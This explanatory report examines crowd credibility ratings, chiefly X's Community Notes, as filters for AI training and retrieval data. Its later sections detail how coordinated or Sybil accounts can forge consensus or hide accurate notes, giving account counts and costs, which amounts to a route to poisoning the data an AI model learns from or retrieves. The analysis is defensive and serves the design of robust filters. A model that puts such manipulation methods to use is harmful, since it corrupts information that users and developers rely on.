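# Crowd credibility ratings as filters for AI training and retrieval data

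## What are crowd credibility signals, and where could they filter data?

A crowd credibility signal is a rating that many people give to a claim, document or source, backing it with money, reputation or voting weight. Examples include the notes that users attach to misleading posts on the social network X and the prices of contracts in betting markets. People built these signals for human readers, but developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a similar problem on a much larger scale. They must decide which web text a model learns from and which web pages it may consult when it answers a question.

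A model's pretraining corpus is the text it first learns from, and its retrieval index is the searchable store of documents it consults while answering. Developers mostly use software to select documents for both, scoring each page on its wording or on how well it matches a query. Whether a crowd would choose better depends on which crowd it is, what its members rate, and what they stand to lose by rating badly.

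### Four kinds of crowd rating

Bridging-based rating rewards an item for approval from people who usually disagree, instead of counting votes. The best-known example is Community Notes, in which X publishes a contributor's note under a post once "enough contributors from different points of view" have rated the note helpful. New contributors must earn "rating impact" by rating other people's notes before they can write their own, according to the explainer *Community Notes by X*.

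Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, summarises editors' long arguments over whether particular publications are fit to cite. It covers only publications that have come up repeatedly, and its grades run from "generally reliable" down to "deprecated". Wikipedia's own article on the list explains that editors don't intend it as a set of pre-approved sources or a ban list, so a developer who filtered data with it would be using it for a new purpose.

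Stake-weighted curation counts each vote in proportion to the money staked on it. In a token-curated registry, for example, holders of a digital token stake their tokens on votes to add entries to a list or remove them. An applicant typically puts down a deposit and loses it if the holders reject the entry.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, so the price serves as a probability. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Someone must eventually decide what happened and pay the winners, which is called resolution.

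| Signal | What raters stake | What they rate |
|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Standing as a contributor | A note on one post |
| Perennial sources list | Standing among fellow editors | A publication or website |
| Token-curated registry | Tokens with a market price | An entry, such as a source or document |
| Prediction market | Money | A claim about an event |

The right-hand column shows a problem for filtering, because a filter needs a verdict on a page and most of these raters never judge one. A note or a market price covers a single claim, so software would have to find the pages that repeat the claim and work out whether they assert or deny it. A domain rating, one reliability score for everything published on a website, covers a huge number of pages at once but treats a site's best and worst work alike. *Perennial sources list* shows that Wikipedia's editors have run into this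 problem. They rate the *New York Post* as marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else, and they give *Newsweek* a separate grade for the years after 2013.

### From a web crawl to a training corpus

Making a pretraining corpus involves collecting pages, cleaning them, scoring what remains and selecting from it. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages run by a non-profit foundation. The foundation gathers the pages with a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads what it finds. Because the crawler cannot fetch everything, it gives priority to hosts (roughly, websites) with high harmonic centrality, a measure that is higher when fewer links separate a host from the rest of the web.

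Centrality is a poor guide to which pages developers want. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated a crawl with a budget of 10% of the available pages. Visiting the most central hosts first collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as visiting hosts at random, depending on which software scored the pages. An ideal ordering would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. That gap leaves room for another signal, and a domain rating would fit because the crawler already allocates its effort by host.

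Publishers can also limit what data is collected through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files across about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites. It found that 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable share was 23% in September 2023. Compliance is voluntary, but a developer who respects the files loses much reliable news before any filter runs. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) points out that a filter cannot recover a page the crawler never fetched.

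Cleaning removes most of what the crawler fetched. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, says the developers began with 252.6 billion documents. They dropped web addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

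The blocklist is the easiest place to add a credibility signal, because only its entries need to change. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another corpus built from Common Crawl, reports that a blocklist cut 41.4 billion unique documents to 39.1 billion, but the list again targeted spam and adult content. Filtering out falsehoods is less common. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual European model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training data and knew of no one who had done so before.

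Next, a small model called a quality classifier scores pages by how closely they resemble examples chosen as good. For Olmo 3, the good examples included answers from a Reddit forum devoted to simple explanations, and conversations between people and chatbots. The bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text. The classifier does not use the publisher's identity. According to Ostendorff, production pipelines rely only on signals from the text, apart from domain blocklists and collections of pages gathered from links on social networks.

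Ostendorff also measured how much such scores depend on the host. Across ten classifiers, 43% to 62% of the variation was between hosts, and the rest was between pages on the same host. If credibility varies in a similar way, a domain rating could capture at most about half of that variation, but this would need checking.

The last step, selection, can set how often each page is repeated as well as which pages are dropped. The Olmo 3 developers sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. In one example of their method, they discard the bottom 40% of a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of weighting by tier. A crowd rating could therefore move a page up or down a tier without being the only factor in whether the page is kept.

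### How a retrieval system finds pages

Retrieval happens later, each time someone asks a question. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into seven stages. The system first splits documents into passages and indexes them in two ways, one for matching exact words and one for matching meaning. When a question arrives, the system rewrites it as one or more search queries and pulls a wide pool of candidate passages from the index. A slower, more accurate model re-ranks the pool. The system then gives the top few passages to the language model, which writes an answer from them. Finally, the system shows the sources and logs what it did.

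The early stages largely determine which pages a chatbot cites. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 90 days of chatbot answers to commercial questions, then reran the questions to observe the searches behind the answers. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved, using queries the model had rewritten. Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited them, while properties of the pages explained 2.8%. A credibility rating applied only to the finished answer would come too late to bring in a better page.

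Search engineers have long distinguished relevance (how well a page matches the query) from authority (how much standing it has). *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) notes that a page can have either without the other. A system that ranks by meaning alone measures only relevance, and a fluent page of false medical advice may match a medical question perfectly.

One remedy is to multiply the two. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each type of source a reliability weight λ and ranked documents by

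score = similarity to the query × λ.

In a small collection of 120 health documents, the precision of the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but labels already identified the poor sources and the researchers set the weights themselves. A crowd could supply the weights instead. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system in which a source's score rises or falls with user feedback on the answers it contributed to.

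A developer could also keep low-rated sites out of the index altogether, or pass a site's rating to the model alongside the passage.

### Credibility and the things people mistake for it

Credibility is the degree to which a reader has good reason to believe a source or document before checking its claims. Developers usually use "quality" to mean something else. Ostendorff, for example, uses it to mean a page's predicted usefulness for pretraining, which is a stand-in for benchmark scores.

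Quality filters often select for style. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that a filter modelled on Wikipedia mostly keeps neutral, semi-formal, third-person text in Standard American English. Such a filter could keep well-written propaganda and drop a nurse's forum post about a drug's side effects. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, list factual accuracy and quality of expression separately when they compare corpus pipelines. By their account, the widely used corpora C4 and DCLM do not address factual accuracy, and FineWeb and Nemotron-CC capture it only in part. The comparison favours their own system, giving it full marks, but it is consistent with how developers train their classifiers.

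Popularity is no better a substitute. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 15 misinformation sites among the 10,000 most visited domains on the web.

Truth is harder to separate from credibility, since a credible source is one that is usually right. But a claim can differ from its source's record, as when a careful newspaper sometimes prints an error or a disreputable site prints a fact. Researchers often have to rate the source instead of the claim. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's recommendation algorithm, labels posts by the publisher they link to, because no verdict on the claim exists when X first recommends the post. A prediction market comes closest to rating truth itself, but only for claims that somebody can eventually settle.

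### What a filter does, and how it goes wrong

A filter can remove a doubtful item, down-weight it (count it less in training or ranking), or label it (keep it with its rating attached). It can err through false exclusion, which keeps out reliable material, or false admission, which lets in unreliable or hostile material.

The balance of errors depends heavily on how rare unreliable pages are. Suppose a collection holds 1,000,000 pages, 2% of them are unreliable, and a filter correctly classifies 90% of each kind.

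| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable pages | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Reliable pages | 98,000 | 882,000 | 980,000 |
| All pages | 116,000 | 884,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter removes 116,000 pages, and 98,000 of them, about 84%, are reliable pages removed by mistake. There are so many reliable pages that wrongly removing 10% of them far exceeds the 18,000 unreliable pages the filter catches. The filter would have to classify more than 98% of reliable pages correctly to reduce mistakes to half of all removals while still catching 18,000 unreliable pages.

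The filter still cuts the unreliable share of the remaining pages from 2% to about 0.2%. But it removes 98,000 reliable pages along with 18,000 unreliable ones, so it is worth using only if an unreliable page does more than about 5.4 times as much harm as a reliable page does good. That may well be true for a corpus of billions of ordinary pages, but it probably isn't when the page at risk is the only detailed one on a rare disease.

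Halving the weight of every flagged page would halve both the benefit and the loss from removing those pages, so down-weighting is not better by itself. It does better than removal when the weight depends on the strength of the rating, so that borderline pages lose little, or when a reliable page is still much more useful at reduced weight than if it were removed.

Base rates also vary widely between collections. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state media in the FineWeb corpora. The share was 0.19% of English pages in 2025 but 17.8% of all Uyghur pages. State media is not the same as unreliable media, since the category includes the BBC as well as Russia's RT, but the figures illustrate the variation. A filter that identified state media with 90% accuracy would be wrong in about 98% of its removals in English and about 34% in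 Uyghur.

To measure a signal's accuracy, researchers need a reference standard, a separate judgement of which sources are reliable. For news, this is usually a set of expert ratings. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses one of the largest, a set of scores for 11,520 news domains that Lin and colleagues derived from six databases. The study counts domains below 0.33 as unreliable and those above 0.66 as reliable. Both thresholds are choices, and moving them changes how accurate any signal appears. Domain ratings also can't show whether a signal was right about a particular page. Scientific claims have a firmer standard, because other researchers can repeat the experiment.

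A crowd signal has to pass three tests before a developer can sensibly filter with it. The first is accuracy against a stated reference standard, at a realistic base rate. Another is how hard the signal is to corrupt, meaning how much money, how many accounts or how much patience an attacker needs to move a rating. *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes*, by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes a Telegram channel whose owner asked more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on X. About a day later, the note had lost its "helpful" status. The timing does not prove that the subscribers caused the change, but the request took almost no money or effort. An attacker would gain far more by moving a rating if it also decided which data AI models use for training or retrieval, instead of only whether a note appears under a post.

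Crowd ratings are also incomplete, because some people never rate and many sources are never rated. Wikipedia's editors have no entry for a local newspaper whose reliability nobody has debated, and traders don't open markets on most web content. A filter still has to handle those pages, and if it treats a missing rating as a bad one, it will exclude obscure sources along with unreliable ones.

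## How does bridging-based rating work, and how accurate is it?

Outsiders can examine Community Notes more closely than most crowd ratings, because X publishes its scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. Meta, TikTok and Google have since launched similar systems. According to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), X and Meta are the only companies known to have disclosed a bridging algorithm for fact-checking, and both use the same core method. Four of the paper's authors work on Community Notes.

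Contributors rate each proposed note, usually a sentence or two with a link to a source, as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm estimates how much of a note's approval comes from raters who share its viewpoint, and scores the note on the rest. Averaging the ratings would let whichever political side had more raters decide.

### The scoring model

The method, matrix factorisation, comes from recommender systems, where it predicts how someone will rate a film from the few films that person has already rated. Community Notes uses it to predict each rating as a sum of four terms:

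predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The first term, μ, is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is the leniency of rater u. The note intercept, i_n, is the part of the note's approval that viewpoints and leniency do not explain. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n are single numbers for the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ.

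According to *Community Notes by X*, the software gives similar factors to people who rate alike, and the resulting scale runs roughly from the political left (negative) to the right (positive). The software is given no information about the raters' politics.

The software chooses all these numbers together, by making the following total as small as it can over every rating in the data:

sum of [ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²) ]

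Minimizing the squared error brings the predictions closer to the actual ratings. The other two terms penalize large intercepts and factors. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors, so the penalty on an intercept is five times that on a factor of the same size. The model therefore explains approval by shared viewpoint where possible, and raises the intercept only for the approval that remains.

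X shows a note when its intercept exceeds about 0.40 and its viewpoint factor, f_n, lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It marks a note as unhelpful when the intercept falls below −0.05 − 0.8 × |f_n|, so a one-sided note needs a much lower intercept before X rejects it. Notes that meet neither condition keep the status "needs more ratings".

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people rate a note, and the software has already estimated each rater's leniency and viewpoint. All are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and each has a viewpoint score of either +0.5 or −0.5. With μ at 0.2, a "helpful" rating is 0.8 above μ and a "not helpful" rating is 0.2 below it. The software now has to estimate only i_n and f_n.

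If all 100 raters sit at +0.5 and approve, the software has to minimise, for each rating,

(0.8 − i_n − 0.5 × f_n)² + 0.15 × i_n² + 0.03 × f_n²

Setting the derivative with respect to each unknown to zero gives f_n = 2.5 × i_n and i_n = 0.8 / 2.4, or 0.33, so the note fails despite unanimous approval. An intercept of about 0.70 could fit the same ratings on its own, but the total loss would be 0.083 per rating instead of 0.040.

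If the raters split evenly between +0.5 and −0.5 and all approve the note, the viewpoint factor can't improve the overall fit, because any value that raises the prediction for one half lowers it for the other. The factor is therefore zero, i_n is 0.8 / 1.15, or 0.70, and the note passes. The same calculation gives the results for three other mixes of raters.

| Raters at +0.5 | Raters at −0.5 | Approval | i_n | f_n | Shown? |
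|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, all approve | None | 100% | 0.33 | 0.83 | No |
| 50, all approve | 50, all approve | 100% | 0.70 | 0 | Yes |
| 90, all approve | 10, all reject | 90% | 0.30 | 0.90 | No |
| 50, of whom 35 approve | 50, of whom 35 approve | 70% | 0.43 | 0 | Yes |
| 95, all approve | 5, all approve | 100% | 0.52 | 0.45 | Yes |

By design, a note with 90% approval can fail while one with 70% approval passes. If raters are evenly split between two sides, about two-thirds of each side must approve a note for it to pass.

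In the last row, five approvals from the other side are enough if nobody there objects, because those five are the only evidence of how people at −0.5 respond. This makes good use of scarce ratings, but it also helps a group that can place a few accounts on each side.

In this calculation, five approvals would produce the same intercept as five thousand. X requires at least five ratings and also refits the model several times with imaginary raters who give extreme ratings. These added ratings greatly shift the intercept of a note with few real ratings. *Community Notes by X* reports, with some uncertainty, that a note must clear the threshold at the low end of the resulting range.

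### Which raters count

X fits the model twice. After the first round, it checks how often each person's ratings matched each note's eventual verdict, counting only ratings made before that verdict was public. It excludes people whose ratings matched less than about two-thirds of the time from the second round, which decides the notes' status. New contributors earn their "rating impact" similarly, by correctly anticipating at least five outcomes.

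*Community Notes by X* objects that the rule for removing raters asks them both to give their honest opinion and to predict everyone else's, which are incompatible tasks. The rule does remove careless and hostile raters, but it would also remove a specialist who regularly spots errors that most people miss. Such specialists are more important for a credibility filter than most other raters.

If enough raters attach the same criticism, such as missing sources, to a note, the intercept threshold for that note rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

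### How accurate are the notes that X displays?

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, so they can agree that a false note is helpful or reject a true one. Their approval therefore cannot replace a reference standard.

Wojcik and colleagues (2022) introduced the algorithm in *Birdwatch*, a paper that uses the programme's original name. They prioritised precision over recall, accepting that the system would miss many good notes if that kept poor ones off the site. Chuai and colleagues cite this paper among the evidence that the algorithm selects accurate notes. They also cite experiments in which small, politically balanced crowds came close to the accuracy of professional fact-checkers.

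Those experiments are encouraging, but their results do not transfer directly to Community Notes. Its contributors are volunteers who choose what to rate, so the crowd rating any given note may not be balanced. Evaluations of displayed notes also cannot measure how many accurate notes X withholds, which would be false exclusions in a filter. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a claim of vote-rigging in Los Angeles that officials and fact-checkers disputed, but no proposed note on it passed.

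The crowd also depends to some extent on experts. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) collected 1.5 million notes written up to January 2025. They removed notes that were not in English, argued that a post was not misleading, or were about advertising or spam, which left 664,000. They classified every link by the kind of site it led to, using hand-made lists of domains and a language model for the rest.

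At least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-checker. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. An earlier study found a lower overall share, 1.2%, possibly because it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking desks as news.

Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on professional fact-checking. Their figures support a weaker claim, since 93% of helpful notes cited no fact-checker directly, though some of those may have used a fact-checker's work through a news article. In 400 pairs of posts and notes that the researchers annotated by hand, notes were much more likely to cite a fact-checker when the claim belonged to a wider narrative or conspiracy theory. Notes are too short to refute a conspiracy theory, so note writers link to someone who has already refuted it.

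In a sample of 20,000 notes with at least 50 ratings each, notes that cited fact-checkers scored higher on average. But raters were also more likely to complain that the sources in these notes were missing or unreliable, presumably because some people distrust fact-checkers. Because some notes cite fact-checks, a developer who combined Community Notes with a database of fact-checks would count some of the same judgements twice. Both signals would also weaken if fact-checking organisations lost their funding.

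The published data also include every note that failed to win approval. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated a television clip of a Boston protest to 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and a senator based a post on them. Software that collected notes without checking their status would also rely on unapproved notes, and on a large scale.

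### How much do the notes cover, and for how long?

Selvam and colleagues counted 1.85 million notes in the data published in January 2025. Of these, 88.1% still needed more ratings, while X was displaying 7.9% as helpful and had marked 4.0% as unhelpful. Individual ratings were far more favourable, with 59.7% of the 126.9 million marked "helpful". A filter that accepted only notes the algorithm had approved would discard more than 90% of the notes submitted.

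*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street of data from September 2025 to March 2026, describes two kinds of undecided notes. Some have too few ratings. Others may have dozens of favourable ratings, but a separate check has held them back because the support comes mainly from one political side. A developer should treat the two groups differently, since only the second has really been judged.

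Approval can also be temporary. Chuai and colleagues followed 437,396 notes between late 2022 and July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, but 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Of all the notes, 7.0% gained helpful status and kept it through the study.

X has some protection against flickering. A displayed note keeps its status until its intercept falls to about 0.39, slightly below the threshold, and newer rules hold some notes back while they gather more ratings. But once a note is public, many more people see and rate it. Chuai and colleagues sorted these raters by whether they had usually agreed with the note's author when rating other notes. After the note was displayed, raters who usually agreed with the author became more supportive, and those who usually disagreed became more negative. The researchers' simulations suggest that ratings from those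 who usually disagreed account for a substantial part of the disappearances.

Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by influential users. Some of this may be correction, since a larger crowd can find errors that the early raters missed, but much of it looks more like the result of partisans adding their ratings later. A developer who copied each note as soon as X displayed it would find that three in ten later lost their approval. A retrieval system can update its ratings every day, but a model that has finished pretraining has already learned from the old ones.

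Speed matters for retrieval too. Borenstein and colleagues cite an estimate that a note took 15.5 hours on average to reach the required agreement. In R Street's more recent data, the median time to a verdict was about six hours. That is fast enough for a training corpus, but a chatbot answering questions about breaking news would often have to respond before a note had a verdict.

### Who writes the notes now?

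There were always fewer note writers than raters. In 2024, between 30,000 and 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note, according to the news publication Indicator. The most prolific 1% of writers wrote almost a third of all helpful notes.

In July 2025, X began letting people submit AI-written notes. R Street identified the AI writers by a label in X's enrolment records and found 24 active accounts. These wrote 31,464 notes over seven months, or 7.4% of the total. Human contributors rated the notes in the usual way.

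| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of notes that X displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Notes citing at least one web link | 100% | 87.8% |
| Median length in characters | 363 | 245 |
| Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

The comparison probably overstates the AI writers' advantage somewhat. They can write only about posts they classify as misleading, whereas 17.6% of human notes argue that a post is not misleading, and raters may see little need for those. The AI writers' lead was still large within individual subjects. For example, X displayed 15.8% of their political notes, compared with 5.7% of the human ones. Raters praised the AI notes for their directness, sourcing and neutral tone, and most often complained that they were unnecessary.

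None of these figures measures accuracy. People on both sides may approve of a language model's notes because the model is good at finding facts or because they like its calm, well-referenced style, and we can't tell which from the ratings. If style is part of the explanation, AI writers could raise the share of approved notes without making approved notes more reliable.

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes on X, according to Indicator. DiResta reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Indicator reports that X has announced that human writers will "refine" notes that bots propose.

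People still decide which notes appear, so the rating remains a crowd signal. But a few operators now choose what to check, and a subject their software doesn't cover may get no note.

The bots also can't read some websites. DiResta built one to correct rumours about American elections and found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so the bot had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an election official had already published. Many reputable news sites also block AI crawlers, so a signal that depends on AI writers has some of the same gaps in coverage that a developer might want it to fill.

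### What would have to change to rate web pages?

There are too many pages for people to rate one by one. Getting five ratings, the minimum for a note, for each of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated documents would take 48.5 billion ratings, about 380 times as many as Community Notes collected in its first four years.

Rating websites is more manageable. Community Notes uses 908 ratings for every human-written note it displays. Even at that rate, rating the 11,520 news domains in Lin and colleagues' set would take about 10.5 million ratings, roughly 8% of what the programme had gathered by January 2025.

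Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the standard model, after accounting for ideology, gives every rater equal influence on a note's quality score. Their version is designed to reach a verdict from fewer ratings, which would help most with little-known sites.

Collecting enough ratings is easier than getting people with different viewpoints to rate the same items. The model can place two people on the same viewpoint scale only if they have rated some of the same items, or if a chain of other raters with shared items connects them. On X, a viral post draws people from both sides to rate the same note. But readers of a left-wing magazine and readers of a right-wing one may not bother to rate any of the same websites.

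X has already had this problem with its own contributors. When groups of raters overlapped too little, their scales could flip relative to each other between runs, so that +0.5 in one group meant the same as −0.5 in another, which made approval from "both sides" meaningless. X deals with this by fitting the model to one group of contributors first and using the result as a starting point for everyone else. A system for rating websites would need a similar anchor, such as a few dozen well-known sites that every rater has to score.

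The note in the first row of the worked example failed although nobody objected to it, because no one from the other side had rated it. A website for dairy farmers or a regional newspaper could fail in the same way because its readers have similar politics. The remedy is to assign sites to raters from across the scale rather than letting them choose what to rate, which is how X works. But assigned raters would know less about the sites they judged and would have to spend time reading them.

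Rating whole websites would also require a different question. A note is short enough to check in a minute or two, and "helpful" refers to its effect on one post. Many people would judge an entire website's reliability by its reputation, and reputations are often partisan. The viewpoint factor would then explain most of the ratings, leaving little for the intercept to measure. Raters could instead see several articles drawn at random from the site and judge whether the evidence supports the articles' main claims, which would come closer to measuring credibility.

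A single left-right scale may also be too crude, because people sometimes disagree about websites along other lines, such as alternative medicine, religion and national loyalties. If the model omits one of these divides, a site can appear to have broad support because people in both parties approve of it, even when all of them are on the same side of the omitted divide. Adding dimensions would help, but for each one the software would have to estimate another number for every rater and every site, and ratings are already scarce.

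The cut-off would also need to change. X chose 0.40 for a system in which showing a bad note is harmful and withholding a good one does little harm. An equally strict rule for a corpus would discard a lot of good text. Developers could instead use the intercept as a sliding weight and leave unrated sites at their normal weight.

One shortcut is to count how often helpful notes cite each website. This needs no new ratings, but a citation shows only that a page was useful for correcting a particular post. For example, in R Street's list of the sites that human note writers cite most often, three of the top eight are parts of X itself, and another high entry is a browser extension that detects cryptocurrency scams.

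## Can a coordinated group control a bridging system?

A coordinated group might want to get a bad note shown or a good note hidden. Bridging makes it fairly hard to forge support for a bad note, because the group's members must look like people who usually disagree with each other. Bridging protects good notes much less, because a few objections can push one back below the threshold. This is a concern for developers who exclude low-rated sources, since a group could use the same tactic to keep a reliable website out of a model's data.

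### Forging agreement

The scoring model infers each rater's viewpoint only from past ratings. Someone who runs several accounts can therefore give them different rating histories, so that they look like people who disagree. If these Sybil accounts later approve the same note, the model counts their approval as agreement between opposing sides. Selvam and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus".

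Their team came from Stanford University and X's Community Notes staff, and the lead author had been an intern at X. They knew the system well but also had an interest in how its defences looked. They only simulated the attack, using public data from January 2025, and tested only the core scoring model.

In the simulation, 100 invented accounts reached viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4, which covers much of the range of real raters. The researchers then estimated how many extra ratings would lift each note less than two weeks old, whose status could still change, above the display threshold of 0.40. The table gives the share of these notes that needed fewer than ten.

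| Notes scoring below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated unhelpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes accounts with more extreme viewpoints than the simulated ones achieved. The figure is 7.0% for the range they did achieve. No small group could get a note displayed if raters had clearly rejected it. Most of the vulnerable notes already scored fairly close to the threshold. Many of those may be accurate notes that lack ratings, so these percentages overstate how often a group could get a falsehood displayed.

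The researchers also found that a "not helpful" rating can, in rare cases, raise a note's score. For each note, the model in effect plots the ratings against the raters' viewpoints and fits a straight line. The score is the line's height at the middle of the viewpoint scale. A low rating from someone at one extreme can tilt the line so that it is higher at the middle. A platform therefore cannot detect every forgery by looking for suspicious approvals.

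Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs $30.50. This covers ten phone numbers at $3 a month, because X requires a verified number, and ten ratings at five cents of labour each. A first attempt would cost more, because X accepts only accounts at least six months old, and each account needs a rating history before it has a useful viewpoint. The simulated accounts rated 100 notes each to build that history, which would add $50 in total at the same wage, but a group could spread these costs by reusing the accounts.

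Reusing accounts makes them easier to catch, because X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way and can discard their ratings. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and holds back notes that then score too low. A note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but Selvam and colleagues expect this rule to add little, since forged accounts are already on both sides.

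X added another defence as a result of the research. X asks a sample of contributors to rate a note and calculates a separate score from their ratings alone. If that score differs too much from the overall one, X does not display the note. A coordinated group can't choose to be in the sample. If X sampled 1% of raters, the group would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the estimated cost to about $3,000 a note. That figure comes from the cost formula, not from a trial on the live system.

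Displaying a forged note also exposes it to a much larger crowd, which may vote it down. If a group got a bad website into a training corpus, there would be no such crowd to catch it, because few people outside the company would know the site was there.

### Hiding good notes

Most known attempts at manipulation have aimed to hide notes. Indicator found five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove corrective notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party or its candidates. The five voted down 97% of the corrective notes on these posts. They also submitted their own notes, sometimes in identical words, arguing that the posts needed no correction. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election.

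An unusually high share of the notes these accounts targeted lost their helpful status. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and it reports that their arguments were sometimes right and their efforts sometimes failed. It is also unclear how many of the notes would have disappeared anyway, as political notes often do. Chuai and colleagues found that notes on posts by right-leaning authors disappeared somewhat less often than notes on posts by left-leaning authors.

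Other groups organise in public. Besides the Telegram channel owner's request that subscribers vote down a note, CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) counted at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and another one.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) compared hiding and forging directly. Laprevotte rebuilt X's core scoring model, then took 10,000 notes that the model displayed and 10,000 that it left undecided. For each note, he simulated extra ratings from up to 20 coordinated accounts with established rating histories.

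| Accounts | Displayed notes hidden | Undecided notes promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

A single account could hide about a quarter of the displayed notes, and a group of five, as in the UK case, could hide two-thirds. Brand-new accounts had less effect, but one could still hide 13.6%. These percentages are rough because the rebuilt model left out several of X's filters and approved only about 60% of the notes that X's core model had published. But for small groups, the gap between hiding and forging is so wide that more accurate modelling would probably not reverse it. The gap narrows considerably by 20 accounts.

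### Why hiding takes so few ratings

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The worked example in the previous section applied the penalty on large intercepts once per rating, but X's live system gives every note the same total penalty. Laprevotte calculates that this has the effect of adding about nine neutral ratings to each note. If the raters are evenly balanced between the two sides, so that viewpoint explains nothing, the score is

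score = sum of (rating − what that rater usually gives) / (number of ratings + 9)

In Selvam and colleagues' data, the average rater usually gives about 0.34, so a "helpful" rating (1) adds 0.66 to the sum and a "not helpful" rating (0) subtracts 0.34. New ratings must add an average of 0.40 each to hold a note at the 0.40 threshold. A "helpful" rating exceeds this by 0.26 and a "not helpful" rating falls short by 0.74, so it takes almost three "helpful" ratings to offset one "not helpful" rating.

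Displayed notes also tend to score just above the threshold, with a median of 0.416 in Laprevotte's reconstruction. The next table applies the formula to a note that already has 100 ratings.

| Starting score | Target | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.416 | Below 0.39, where X withdraws a displayed note | 4 "not helpful" |
| 0.24 | Above 0.40, where X displays a note | 68 "helpful" |
| 0.416 | Below −0.05, where X marks a note unhelpful | 176 "not helpful" |

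These figures are for average raters. A group would need fewer ratings if its accounts had carefully chosen viewpoints or if it targeted a note with few ratings. But promoting a mediocre note would still take far more ratings than hiding a typical displayed one.

The bridging requirement adds to the imbalance because a note needs support from both sides, while serious opposition from one side can be enough to stop it. Faking agreement requires people to pose as their opponents, but real partisans can hide a note by rating as themselves. Hiding is also harder to police because X can't easily distinguish an organised group from people who sincerely dislike the same note.

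Most of X's safeguards work by withholding notes, so they don't help when a group suppresses a good one. These include the rule requiring four approvals from each side, the recalculation without the most active raters, and the sampled score. Discarding the ratings of coordinated accounts could help against both the suppression of good notes and the promotion of bad ones. X also fixes a note's status after two weeks, so a hostile group has to act before then.

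### Could bad raters break the whole system?

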